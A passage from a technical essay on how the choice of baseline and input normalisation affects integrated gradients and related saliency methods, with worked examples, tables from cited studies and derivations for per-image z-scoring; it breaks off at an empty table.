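Temperature is the standard example. In the drinks model, if the baseline is 20 °C and the household's temperature is 21 °C, the attribution is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In Fahrenheit the two temperatures are 68 and 69.8, and the gradient is 0.5/1.8 ≈ 0.278 per degree, so the attribution is 0.278 × 1.8 = 0.5 again. But if the analyst uses a baseline of zero in both units, the attribution is 10.5 in Celsius and 19.4 in Fahrenheit, and the latter is more than the whole predicted spending of $16.50. The Fahrenheit attribution is larger because 0 °F is about −18 °C, a much colder baseline than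 0 °C.

Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, demonstrated the property on house prices in New Taipei City. They predicted a house's value from six features using a Gaussian process, a type of regression that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. They then explained the prediction for one house outside the training data, using the average of all the houses as the baseline. Normalisation changed the input values greatly but left the attributions identical. With or without it, being further than average from the subway lowered the house's predicted value.

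Affine scale invariance is a theorem, so this result is more a check on the calculation than new evidence. It also illustrates a baseline that needs no special care, since changing the units doesn't change which house is average. Butler and colleagues draw the conclusion, important for applied papers, that normalisation does not distort these attributions by itself. If the attributions change, it is because training on normalised data produced a different model. They add that Gaussian processes benefit especially from normalisation in training, so such a change is a real possibility.

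### Is the method at fault, or the baseline?

Affine scale invariance lets us work out exactly what the failed maps in the MNIST experiments show. The second network's inputs are coded from −1 to 0, so zero is white. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline on this network are therefore the same as integrated gradients with an all-white baseline on the first. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that any input equal to its baseline value gets an attribution of zero. The white strokes therefore get zero attribution with a white baseline, as the background does with a black one.

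The same translation works for the shift that contains the cat. An all-zero baseline in the shifted data corresponds to the image $-m$ in the original coding, which is a faint negative of that shift. A digit differs from this baseline by the digit plus the cat, so both appear in the map. By completeness, the attributions still add up to the difference between the network's scores for the digit and the baseline, so the map is accurate for this comparison, although nobody would choose to make it.

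If the analyst adds the cat to the baseline as well as to the images, integrated gradients produces the original map again. The same holds for the checkerboard and every other constant shift, so all the failures of integrated gradients in these experiments disappear. The failures come from the rule for choosing the baseline. A baseline of zeros does not change with the data under any shift. A baseline set to the lowest value in the dataset changes correctly under a uniform shift but not under a checkerboard. It also fails when a greyscale image is inverted, because the lowest value then represents what used to be white. A baseline set to the average image changes correctly in all of these cases, provided the average is computed separately for each pixel.

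This reply contradicts Kindermans and colleagues less than it may seem to. They say that integrated gradients leave the baseline open, and they call for research into how to choose it. I think most readers of the proof would agree that they go too far in calling the shifted maps incorrect attributions.

Their practical warning still applies, because an analyst who receives a network and a set of preprocessed files may not know what a value of zero represents in those files.

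Gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation use zero as a fixed baseline, so choosing a better one requires changing the formula. For gradient times input, this only means multiplying the gradient by $x_i-r_i$ instead of $x_i$. The resulting attributions are invariant to shift and scale, by the same cancellation as in the proof, but they can still be badly wrong. Sun and Sundararajan give the example of a firm whose spending is the product of the quantity it buys, the price in a foreign currency and the exchange rate. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86.

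| Method | Quantity | Price | Exchange rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final gradient times difference | 18.0 | 82.5 | 30.0 | 130.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.6 | 62.3 | 15.1 | 86.0 |

Changing the currency or the unit of quantity would not alter either row, but the attributions in the first row add up to 130.5, while the actual change was 86.

Two methods can also be invariant and complete and still disagree. Sundararajan and Najmi compare integrated gradients with Baseline Shapley, which switches features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the resulting changes in the output. For the function $(x_1+x_2)^3$, with $x_1=5$, $x_2=1$ and a baseline of zero, the attributions must sum to 216. Integrated gradients assigns 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, while Baseline Shapley assigns 170 and 46. Neither result depends on the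 inputs' units, so affine scale invariance gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

Subtracting one zero-baseline map from another does not cancel out the choice of zero, as Sun and Sundararajan note. An analyst might try this to explain why a patient's risk score rose between two visits. Suppose the score is the product of two measurements, $u$ and $v$, which rise from (1, 1) to (2, 3), so that the score rises by 5. Subtracting the first visit's map from the second's gives 2.5 to each measurement. If the clinic had recorded $u$ on a scale with its zero 10 units lower, the same subtraction would give 12.5 to $u$ and −7.5 to $v$. Using the first visit as the baseline for the second gives 2 to $u$ and 3 to $v$ on either scale.

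### Logarithms, gamma correction, equalisation and whitening

The proof assumes that straight lines stay straight and that each feature has its own fixed constants. Many preprocessing steps break one of these conditions, and then the attributions can change even if the analyst converts the baseline correctly.

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023), when a function is a product of powers and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients divide the output in proportion to the exponents. For $f=p\,q^2$ with $p=2$ and $q=3$, the output is 18, of which $p$ gets a third (6) and $q$ gets two thirds (12). If the dataset records $s=q^2=9$ instead, the function becomes $p\,s$, with equal exponents, and each feature gets 9. The model, input and baseline are the same, but the path between the baseline and the input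 is different. Halfway to $q=3$ is 1.5, which corresponds to $s=2.25$, but halfway to $s=9$ is 4.5.

Gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to a fixed power to adjust brightness, can change integrated gradients even though it leaves a black baseline black. With a gamma of one half, a pixel of 0.64 becomes 0.8. Halfway to black is 0.32 on the original scale but 0.4 on the corrected scale, which corresponds to an original value of 0.16. The method therefore averages gradients over darker images after gamma correction, and the network may respond to those images differently.

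Logarithms also bend the path. Because zero has no logarithm, a household with no income cannot be the baseline for a model that uses log income unless someone first adds a constant to income, and the choice of constant affects the result.

Bending the path changes attributions only when features interact. Sun and Sundararajan note that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution is the change in its own term. The drinks model is such a sum, so income's attribution, measured from the average household, is 1.0 whether the model uses income or its logarithm. Image classifiers depend heavily on combinations of pixels, so bending the path can change their attributions.

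Baseline Shapley does not change under any of these one-feature transformations, because it evaluates the model only at combinations of the original and baseline values. In the example above, it splits the 18 equally in both codings. This extra invariance does not make it the more faithful method. Sundararajan and Najmi observe that it tends to build less realistic inputs, such as photographs with some pixels replaced by black, whereas integrated gradients with a black baseline uses only dimmer versions of the photograph. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer proportional splits, and consider an equal division naive when one feature enters a product with an exponent of 100 and another with an exponent of 1. But that preference depends on how the data were recorded, because integrated gradients would also divide the output equally if the hundredth power were recorded as the feature.

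Histogram equalisation spreads out an image's intensities so that each part of the brightness range is about equally common. With one fixed curve for the whole dataset, it acts like gamma correction with a more complicated shape. But software usually computes the curve from each image, which leaves no single conversion to apply to the baseline. A uniform black image has only one intensity, so it has nothing to spread out. The local contrast enhancement in Ameen's mammogram study and the Box–Cox transformation in Reddy and Gopinath's soil study fall outside the invariance for similar reasons.

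Whitening keeps straight lines straight but replaces correlated inputs with uncorrelated combinations of them. Suppose a model computes $3x_1+x_2$ from two neighbouring pixels, both with a value of 2. From a black baseline, the pixels receive attributions of 6 and 2. If the two pixels are equally variable, whitening produces their average and their difference, up to scale. The model's output equals four times the average plus the difference, so the average receives 8 and the difference receives 0. The total is the same, but the attributions now describe combinations of pixels instead of individual pixels.

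*Why Groups Matter* (2024) extends affine scale invariance, originally defined for transformations of one feature at a time, to groups of features, such as several that describe a borrower's past-due payments. Its method, GShap, gives attributions that do not change under any invertible transformation within a group. Integrated gradients also preserve a group's total attribution when the transformation is linear and stays within the group. These properties help with a handful of financial variables, but whitening a whole image mixes every pixel with every other. The entire image is then the only group, and it receives a single number instead of a saliency map.

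If a preprocessing step is differentiable, as gamma correction and whitening are, the analyst can keep the map in terms of the original pixels by treating the step as the network's first layer. The analyst then chooses the baseline and draws the straight line from it to the input in the original pixel space. Two laboratories that do this for equivalent networks will get the same map. But they will still have chosen one scale on which to draw the line, and nothing about the network makes that scale preferable to another.

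### Each method under shift and scale

The table assumes fixed constants and an equivalent network. The entries for shifts agree with the MNIST experiments, and those for rescaling follow from the factors of $\sigma_i$ in each formula. Singla and colleagues note that multiplying the scores by $\sigma_i$ does not affect the visualisation if every pixel has the same $\sigma_i$.

| Method | Same shift for every pixel | Different shift for each pixel (checkerboard, cat) | Division by $\sigma_i$, no shift |
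|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Same | Same | Multiplied by $\sigma_i$ |
| Guided backpropagation | Same | Same | Multiplied by $\sigma_i$ |
| SmoothGrad on gradients | Same | Same | Multiplied by $\sigma_i$, if the noise is rescaled too |
| Gradient times input | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, zero reference | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Integrated gradients from zeros | Changes | Changes | Same |
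| Integrated gradients from the dataset's lowest value | Same | Changes | Same, if all pixels share one $\sigma$ |
| Integrated gradients, baseline converted with the data | Same | Same | Same |
| PatternAttribution, patterns estimated from the converted data | Same | Same | Same |

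## How much the choice of baseline changes the map

Many analysts use an all-zero baseline for integrated gradients, but it represents a different image under each kind of normalisation. The table shows an all-zero array converted back to original pixel values between 0 and 255.

| Input coding | Original value of a zero | What an all-zero array shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (divide by 255) | 0 | A black image |
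| −1 to 1 (divide by 127.5, subtract 1) | 127.5 | A mid-grey image |
| Z-score, one mean per colour channel | The channel's mean | A uniform image in the dataset's average colour |
| Z-score, one mean per pixel position | The mean at that position | The average of all the training images |

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) describes a black baseline as standard practice, and many papers use "zero" and "black" interchangeably. The two are the same only if black has the value zero when the analyst inserts the baseline. In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) rescaled the MNIST digits to run from −0.42 to 2.82, which makes zero a dark grey, 13% of the way from black to white. Tan therefore tested zero and black as separate baselines.

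### Pixels that match the baseline

Integrated gradients gives zero attribution to any pixel that matches its baseline value, however much the network depends on that pixel. With a white baseline, for example, the white strokes of a digit get zero attribution.

This is a serious problem for dark skin lesions. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained networks to distinguish melanoma from two other kinds of lesion. They rejected a black baseline because black is strongly associated with melanoma, so the lesion would get almost no attribution.

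A toy classifier shows the size of the effect. Suppose its melanoma score falls by 1 for each unit increase in brightness at any pixel. One pixel in a dark lesion has a brightness of 0.05, and another in the surrounding skin has a brightness of 0.70.

| Baseline | Lesion pixel | Skin pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | −0.05 | −0.70 |
| Average ImageNet grey (about 0.45) | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| Healthy skin (0.70) | 0.65 | 0 |
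| White (1) | 0.95 | 0.30 |

Every row describes the same classifier exactly. But if the software plots absolute values, as it often does, the black baseline produces a heatmap in which the skin is bright and the lesion is dark. A dermatologist would probably want the comparison with healthy skin.

Margeloiu and colleagues normalised their images with ImageNet's mean and standard deviation, so an all-zero array would have represented grey, not black. Using it as the baseline would have accidentally avoided the problem of black pixels disappearing from the map, but mid-tone pixels would have disappeared instead.

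In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) try baselines of different colours on the same photograph and show that changing the colour only changes which colour gets no attribution. They also give a medical example without images, in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is zero and the baseline is also zero, blood sugar gets no attribution, even though that level would be fatal.

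### What "absent" means for each baseline

Researchers usually justify a baseline by saying that it represents missing information. A network needs a number for every pixel, so they have to choose a value to stand for "missing", and they have proposed many.

| Baseline | What counts as absent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Every pixel has that colour | Pixels of that colour get zero |
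| Mean colour or mean image | Every pixel has its typical value | The mean may not resemble any real input |
| Blurred copy of the input | Fine detail is gone, coarse colour remains | Smooth regions get little attribution |
| Random noise | A pixel could have any value | Some pixels match by chance, and the image is unnatural |
| Most distant image | Every pixel is at the opposite extreme | It contains an outline of the input |
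| Maximum entropy | The network has no preference between classes | Many different inputs can qualify |
| Training examples, averaged | The input is some other example | It needs many samples |
| Counterfactual | The same patient without the disease | It needs a second model to generate it |

The most distant image avoids the blind spot. On a scale from 0 to 1, it replaces bright pixels with 0 and dark ones with 1, so the difference is always at least 0.5. The result is a high-contrast negative of the photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues object that it contains a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents a lack of information.

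A blurred baseline fits most people's idea of missing detail better. But a patch of clear sky looks much the same after blurring, so it gets little attribution even if the network uses it.

A noise baseline can be uniform over the valid range or Gaussian around the input. Gaussian noise has to be rescaled with the data, as in SmoothGrad. Integrated gradients with a Gaussian baseline is closely related to the version of SmoothGrad that multiplies by the input. That version multiplies the gradient at the noisy image by the noisy image, while integrated gradients multiplies gradients taken between the noisy and original images by the noise alone.

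Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* that a black image and uniform noise are both statistical outliers for most pretrained networks. They suspect there may be no baseline that suits every input and stays close to the data.

Some medical papers use a different baseline for each diagnosis. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses patches from tumour-free tissue slides as the baseline for tumour slides. It argues that a dataset mean often favours the most common class, and that random patches may come from the same class as the input, leaving little contrast between the two.

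### Expected gradients

Averaging over many baselines reduces the dependence on any one of them. Expected gradients, which Gabriel Erion and colleagues introduced, draw the baselines from a distribution $D$, usually the training data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim D,\;t\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-r_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(r+t\,(x-r)\bigr)\right]$$

In practice, the software repeatedly picks a training example $r$ at random, picks a random point on the line between $r$ and the input, and multiplies the gradient there by the difference between the input and $r$. It then averages the results. The attributions add up to the network's output for the input minus its average output over $D$. Sturmfels and colleagues note that this sum converges more slowly than for ordinary integrated gradients with the same number of samples.

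Expected gradients averages attributions over baselines drawn from the training data, which generally gives a different result from using the mean of those baselines as a single baseline. Suppose a model of one pixel computes $(x-0.5)^2$, the pixel's squared distance from mid-grey, and half the training pixels are black (0) and half white (1). For a mid-grey input, the mean baseline is also 0.5, so the attribution is 0. Expected gradients gives −0.25, because the model's output is 0 for this input and 0.25 for every training pixel. The two methods agree for a linear model.

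Expected gradients are easier to use when the input coding changes, because their baselines are training examples that go through the same normalisation as the input. The analyst doesn't need to convert the baselines or know what zero represents.

The blind spot does not disappear completely. If the corners of every brain scan in the training set are black, a black corner still gets zero attribution. The paths also pass through unnatural images, since the midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure of both.

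### Comparisons on photographs

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines for Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, on 1,000 correctly classified images. They ranked the pixels by attribution, replaced the highest-ranked ones with either the mean or a blurred version, and tracked the fall in the score for the true class. A faster fall suggests a better baseline. Training examples and uniform noise did better than most of the alternatives. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels by blurring. In a second test, which replaced a box around the centre of the heatmap, all the baselines performed similarly and only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because the main object is usually near the centre of a photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline.

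They also warn against choosing a baseline by how sensible its maps look. They trained a network on digits in which the brightness of the top-left corner encoded the correct label. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, and removing the corner confirmed that the network relied on it heavily. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced maps that looked more sensible.

Goh and colleagues compared a zero baseline with a uniform noise baseline on 1,000 ImageNet images. They replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions, each 15 pixels square, with random noise and measured the area under the curve of the network's score as it fell. A smaller area is better. The noise baseline scored 21.51 against 23.63 for zero on DenseNet121, and 21.05 against 22.87 on ResNet152. Averaging over five noise baselines instead of one barely changed these scores but made the maps smoother. The test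 may favour the noise baseline because it replaces pixels with the same kind of noise.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, measured how sensitive three methods are to the baseline, using a ResNet18 network and 500 ImageNet images. Their score, DiffID, combines two tests. The deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and the insertion test adds them in the same order. Each test's score is the network's average confidence along the way. A good ranking makes confidence fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test, so DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score. The subtraction should also cancel some of the bias from showing the network unnatural images. In the paper's main comparison for this network, integrated gradients scored 0.2560 for insertion and 0.0971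 for deletion, giving a DiffID of 0.1589.

| Method | Zero | Mean | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Guided integrated gradients alter the path so that pixels with small gradients change first. Spectral integrated gradients, the paper's own method, add an image's coarse structure before its fine detail. Each method does best with a different baseline. Most of the spectral method's apparent advantage over ordinary integrated gradients depends on the baseline, since it wins by 0.189 with a zero baseline but by only 0.010 with a blurred one.

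Kim and colleagues call their zero baseline a black image. Its score differs from the mean baseline's, which suggests it was black, unless "mean" refers to each photograph's own average colour. If it was black and the mean was the dataset's, an analyst could raise the DiffID score from 0.156 to 0.272 by switching from 0-to-1 pixels to z-scored ones and leaving the baseline at zero. The network would behave exactly as before, but the analyst might well conclude that normalisation had made the maps more faithful, although switching to a grey baseline would have had the same effect.

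The effect is much smaller in Tan's experiments, where zero and black are closer together on MNIST. Tan replaced pixels that had positive attributions and measured how much the network's confidence fell. On MNIST, the zero baseline scored 0.272 and the black baseline 0.250 with a fully connected network, and 0.531 and 0.504 with a convolutional one. With a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the scores were 0.383 and 0.381.

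A higher score means that the ranking of pixels better predicts what happens when the test overwrites them, which depends on the value the test writes. For a linear model, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that changing this value changes which attribution method is optimal. The scores do not measure the accuracy of integrated gradients, whose attributions add up correctly for every baseline, apart from numerical error.

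### Comparisons on tables and medical scans

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison on five tabular datasets, among them credit card fraud, spam and criminal records. They combined six kinds of baseline with four attribution methods, including integrated gradients, then masked the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured the fall in F1, a measure of classification performance.

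No baseline was best in every case. Constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-data baselines were competitive on average. Uniform noise and the most distant example often did not clearly outperform a random baseline, although uniform noise had done well on photographs. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform noise falls outside the distribution of mixed tabular data, and that the most distant example may be an outlier. On the fraud data, all the baselines performed equally well.

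Haug and colleagues z-scored the continuous features in every dataset, so a constant baseline of zero would have been the average for those features. This may help explain why such a crude baseline performed about as well as baselines drawn from the training data. On raw data, a zero baseline would have represented a transaction of no value at time zero. They encoded categories as integers, however, and for those features zero may be just the first category listed.

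Medical scans show more clearly how the best baseline depends on the data. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) compared baselines on pressure recordings from the oesophagus (manometry), chest X-rays and brain MRI. They scaled all images to between 0 and 1, so zeros are black and ones are white. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well the maps overlap with the regions annotators marked as diseased (1 is perfect).

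| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| White | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Blurred | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Uniform noise | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Training examples | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Counterfactual | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

A black baseline works much better than a white one for brain MRI but slightly worse for chest X-rays. Geiger and colleagues point out that disease sometimes shows up as something missing. In manometry, low values can indicate that normal contractions are absent, so a black baseline matches the disease and suppresses its attribution.

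The counterfactual baseline is a synthetic scan of the same patient without the disease, which a generative model produces by altering the original scan. Healthy tissue should be the same in both images, so it gets close to zero attribution, which removes clutter from the map. For the same reason, a black baseline hides a dark lesion.

A generated baseline could also remove things that a developer needs to see. If the network relies on a hospital's corner marker and the generator leaves the marker unchanged, the marker gets zero attribution. An attentive analyst would notice that the network's score had barely changed between the original scan and the generated one, but the heatmap alone would not show the problem.

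Geiger and colleagues describe their maps as more faithful, but overlap with an annotator's outline measures plausibility. They also ran tests that overwrite pixels, and checked those tests using maps with everything outside the outlines deleted. These maps scored poorly on all three datasets, either because the networks use evidence outside the outlines or because overwriting pixels makes their predictions unreliable. They could not determine which from the experiment, so they did not treat the tests as a measure of clinically meaningful faithfulness. The counterfactuals produce more plausible maps, but it is still unclear whether those maps describe the networks better.

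### Guidelines and a reporting checklist

In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) propose that the baseline should be the closest point to the input that lies both within the distribution of the data and on the decision boundary, where the network scores two classes equally. They choose the closest such point so that the path between it and the input does not cross the boundary again. They tested this approach only on synthetic data, from two-feature problems to 2,500 simulated brain images.

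A weakness of the third rule is that "closest" depends on the units. Suppose a shop uses the drinks model to classify households by whether they will spend more than $15.00 a week. For the household with a temperature of 21 °C and an income of $60,000, the model predicts spending of $16.50. All four baselines below lie exactly on the $15.00 boundary.

| Baseline household | How to arrive at it | Temperature | Income |
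|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C, $60,000 | Closest point in raw units | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| 20.2 °C, $49,213 | Closest point after z-scoring | 0.42 | 1.08 |
| 20 °C, $50,000 | Average household | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 21 °C, $45,000 | Same temperature | 0.00 | 1.50 |

In raw units, a change of three degrees is a much smaller distance than a change of thousands of dollars, so the closest point differs almost entirely in temperature. After z-scoring, income gets most of the attribution. Normalisation has again reversed the explanation, this time by changing which baseline the rule selects. Anyone who follows the guidelines therefore needs to specify how to measure distance.

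Morasso and colleagues also favour their baseline because it produces only positive attributions in their examples. In a linear model this always happens, because each attribution is proportional to the square of the feature's weight. The attributions then don't show whether a feature's value was high or low, so Morasso and colleagues recommend examining the gradients and the differences from the baseline separately.

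Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, leave the choice to the analyst but want it in the open. Their survey draws on 105 works and proposes a ten-item reporting checklist, built around five choices that attribution methods make, often implicitly:

- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference, or "Compared to what?"
- the path from the reference to the input
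- the distribution of perturbations, which defines the neighbourhood around the input
- the conservation rule, which determines what quantity a method passes back through the network

For integrated gradients, the baseline and the path matter most. If a paper reports only "a zero baseline", readers can't tell which input that is without the normalisation constants and the point in the pipeline where the zeros go in. Giving the baseline in original units, such as "black" or "20 °C and $50,000", is simpler and harder to misread.

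### Is there one neutral baseline?

Tan argues that most baselines are uninformative to people, but that what matters is whether they are uninformative to the network. The maximum entropy baseline is the input that makes the network's class probabilities as equal as possible. On MNIST, the uniform shade that gave the highest entropy was close to the shade whose maps best matched a weighted vote of 17 attribution methods. When Tan shifted the data and corrected the network's biases, both shades moved away from zero together, which is good evidence against treating zero as special.

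*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) develops the idea further by setting a target of equal probabilities for all classes, then gradually changing the input until the network's prediction approaches it. This avoids choosing a baseline image by hand. The target does not depend on the input's units, but the search still does, because it limits the size of each step in input space.

Requiring a baseline to be neutral still leaves more than one input to choose from. All four households in the drinks table are neutral, yet temperature's share ranges from $0 to the full $1.50. An image classifier has far more inputs than classes, so many different images will usually leave it undecided. Something else has to determine which one is used, such as closeness to the input, realism or the path of a search algorithm.

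Tan's scores do not clearly show which baseline is best either. On the fully connected network, the maximum entropy baseline scored highest, at 0.321 against 0.274 for the best conventional baselines. On the convolutional network, a uniform version of it scored 0.542 against 0.531 for the zero baseline, but the unrestricted version scored only 0.511. On CIFAR10, Gaussian noise scored highest, at 0.451, and even random maps scored 0.322. The test also used the maximum entropy image as its replacement value, which probably raised the maximum entropy baseline's scores.

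The alternative is to treat each baseline as defining a different question. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes an explicit baseline as an advantage because it "states the question being asked". A forecaster might ask why a prediction differs from the long-term average, and a doctor might ask why a scan differs from a healthy one. Even Martino and Tschiatschek allow their target to favour a chosen alternative class, which turns a neutral reference into a specific comparison.

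I think the evidence favours this view, since the best baseline changed with the dataset, the attribution method and the test. But some baselines are still less useful than others. According to the geoscience paper, an average state that never occurs may be a poor reference for a network trained on real states. The most distant image did badly on tabular data and scored lowest of all the baselines on both of Tan's MNIST networks. Few people would ask how a photograph differs from its negative, and a network's response to that negative is unlikely to tell them much.

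## When each image is normalised by its own statistics

Many medical pipelines z-score each scan with its own mean and standard deviation instead of constants from the training set. For example, Ma, Duan and colleagues cropped 500 MRI slices around the tumour and z-scored each one separately in *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* (2026). This kind of normalisation is meant to keep results stable across scanners. If one machine records every intensity as twice another machine's value plus 30, per-image z-scoring turns both scans into the same array. The network then produces the same output for both, and so the same saliency map if the map is computed on the normalised array.

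The rescaling in per-image z-scoring depends on the image, because every pixel affects the mean and standard deviation used to normalise all the others. In a scan of four pixels with intensities of 10, 20, 20 and 50, where the last is a lesion, the mean is 25 and the standard deviation is 15, so the normalised values are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. If the lesion pixel were also 20, the mean would be 17.5 and the standard deviation 4.33, and the two healthy pixels of 20 would become 0.58 instead of −0.33.

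The constants differ from image to image, so no single adjustment to the first-layer weights can account for them. There is therefore no equivalent network, and the results for fixed constants do not necessarily hold.

### The derivatives of the mean and deviation

Let $x$ be a raw image with $n$ pixels, $\mathbf 1$ a vector of ones and $y=(x-\mu\mathbf 1)/\sigma$ the normalised image. Raising pixel $j$ by a small amount raises the mean by $1/n$ of that amount and the standard deviation by $y_j/n$ of it. Combining these with the direct effect on pixel $j$ gives the Jacobian, the matrix of all the derivatives of $y$ with respect to $x$:

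$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I-\frac{\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top}{n}-\frac{yy^\top}{n}\right)$$

If $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the normalised image, the gradient with respect to the raw image is therefore

$$\nabla_x f=\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(g-\bar g\,\mathbf 1-\overline{gy}\;y\right)$$

where the bars denote averages over the pixels. The first subtraction removes the average gradient, because brightening every pixel equally leaves $y$ unchanged. The second removes the part of the gradient that is proportional to the normalised image itself, because stretching the contrast also leaves $y$ unchanged. The rest passes through, divided by $\sigma$.

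Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization*, proved the corresponding result for a normalisation layer inside a network. The derivative of the mean centres the gradient on zero, and the derivative of the standard deviation reduces the gradient's variance.

A 224 by 224 pixel image can change in 50,176 independent directions, and the Jacobian removes only two of them. A gradient with little component along the overall brightness and contrast directions is therefore left almost intact. If a network responds to bright structures in general, its gradient can lose much more.

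### Three maps of one network

Suppose the network's score is simply the normalised value of the lesion pixel, 1.67. An analyst can compute its gradient map in three ways.

| Practice | Question | Scores for pixels 10, 20, 20, 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the normalised image | What if a value changed after normalisation? | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Hold the statistics fixed | What if a raw pixel changed but the mean and deviation did not? | 0, 0, 0, 0.067 |
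| Differentiate through the statistics | What if the scanner had recorded a slightly different value? | 0.011, −0.007, −0.007, 0.004 |

If a pipeline saves normalised files and the software has no access to the raw ones, the saliency map is computed for the normalised image by default. Taking the gradient with respect to the raw image instead, with the image's statistics held fixed, divides that map by $\sigma$. For any one image, the two heatmaps therefore look identical after scaling for display. They differ when an analyst compares images, because dividing by $\sigma$ gives low-contrast scans larger gradients.

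Differentiating through the statistics gives the darkest pixel the highest score, even though the network uses only the lesion pixel. This map is correct because brightening the lesion pixel also raises the standard deviation, which cancels nearly all of the gain. Brightening the darkest pixel narrows the spread and makes the lesion stand out more. The effect is exaggerated here because the image has only four pixels. In a full-size image, the lesion would score highest by far, and the corrections from the statistics would form a very faint pattern over the whole scan.

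The exact gradient describes the whole pipeline, but only for small changes. Changing the lesion's value from 50 to 20 and normalising again lowers the score by 1.09. The exact gradient predicts a fall of 0.11, and the gradient with fixed statistics predicts a fall of 2.0.

Filvantorkaman and colleagues used min–max scaling on their brain scans, normalising each image by its own extremes. Under this scaling, most pixels affect only their own normalised value, but the brightest and darkest pixels set the scale for the entire image. If the gradient is taken through these statistics, its value at each of those two pixels therefore includes the summed effects of rescaling every other pixel. A single hot pixel could dominate the map, and everything else would look blank if the software scales the heatmap by its maximum.

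### Gradient times input adds up to zero

Many analysts want attributions for the raw pixels, since those are what a radiologist sees. With exact derivatives, gradient times input then fails in a specific way. If the output ignores contrast, multiplying the image by any positive number $c$ leaves it unchanged, so $f(cx)=f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and setting $c=1$ gives

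$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=0$$

The scores always sum to zero, whether the network gives a tumour a probability near 1 or near 0. In the four-pixel scan, they are 0.11, −0.15, −0.15 and 0.19. They still sum to zero with a different uniform baseline, because the output doesn't depend on overall brightness either, which makes the gradients themselves sum to zero.

Holding the statistics fixed avoids the cancellation. The lesion then gets 50/15 = 3.33 relative to black, or 25/15 = 1.67 relative to the scan's own mean, and the other pixels get zero. The difference between 3.33 and 1.67 is the usual effect of moving the zero point.

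### Integrated gradients from a flat image

Integrated gradients usually start from a uniform image such as black, and per-image z-scoring breaks that calculation. Let every pixel of the baseline equal $b$. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the input, the image is

$$x_\alpha=b\mathbf 1+\alpha\,(x-b\mathbf 1)$$

Its mean is $b+\alpha(\mu-b)$ and its standard deviation is $\alpha\sigma$, so the normalised image is

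$$y_\alpha=\frac{\alpha\,(x-\mu\mathbf 1)}{\alpha\sigma}=y$$

The network receives the same array at every point on the path after the baseline, whether the scan is faint or at full intensity. But the gradient with respect to the raw pixels is proportional to $1/(\alpha\sigma)$, so it grows without limit near the baseline.

At the baseline, the normalised image is 0/0. Software avoids this with a small constant $\varepsilon$, typically by dividing by $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$. *Power law graph attention* (2026) proves that a normalisation layer with such a constant is still exactly invariant to shifts, but only approximately invariant to rescaling. Along the integrated gradients path, the normalised image changes from all zeros to $y$ when $\alpha$ is around $\sqrt\varepsilon/\sigma$, which is 0.00007 for the four-pixel scan with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. The entire difference between the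 two outputs comes from this small part of the path, where the invariance to rescaling fails.

The table gives attributions for the four-pixel scan from a black baseline, with derivatives through the statistics.

| Method | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
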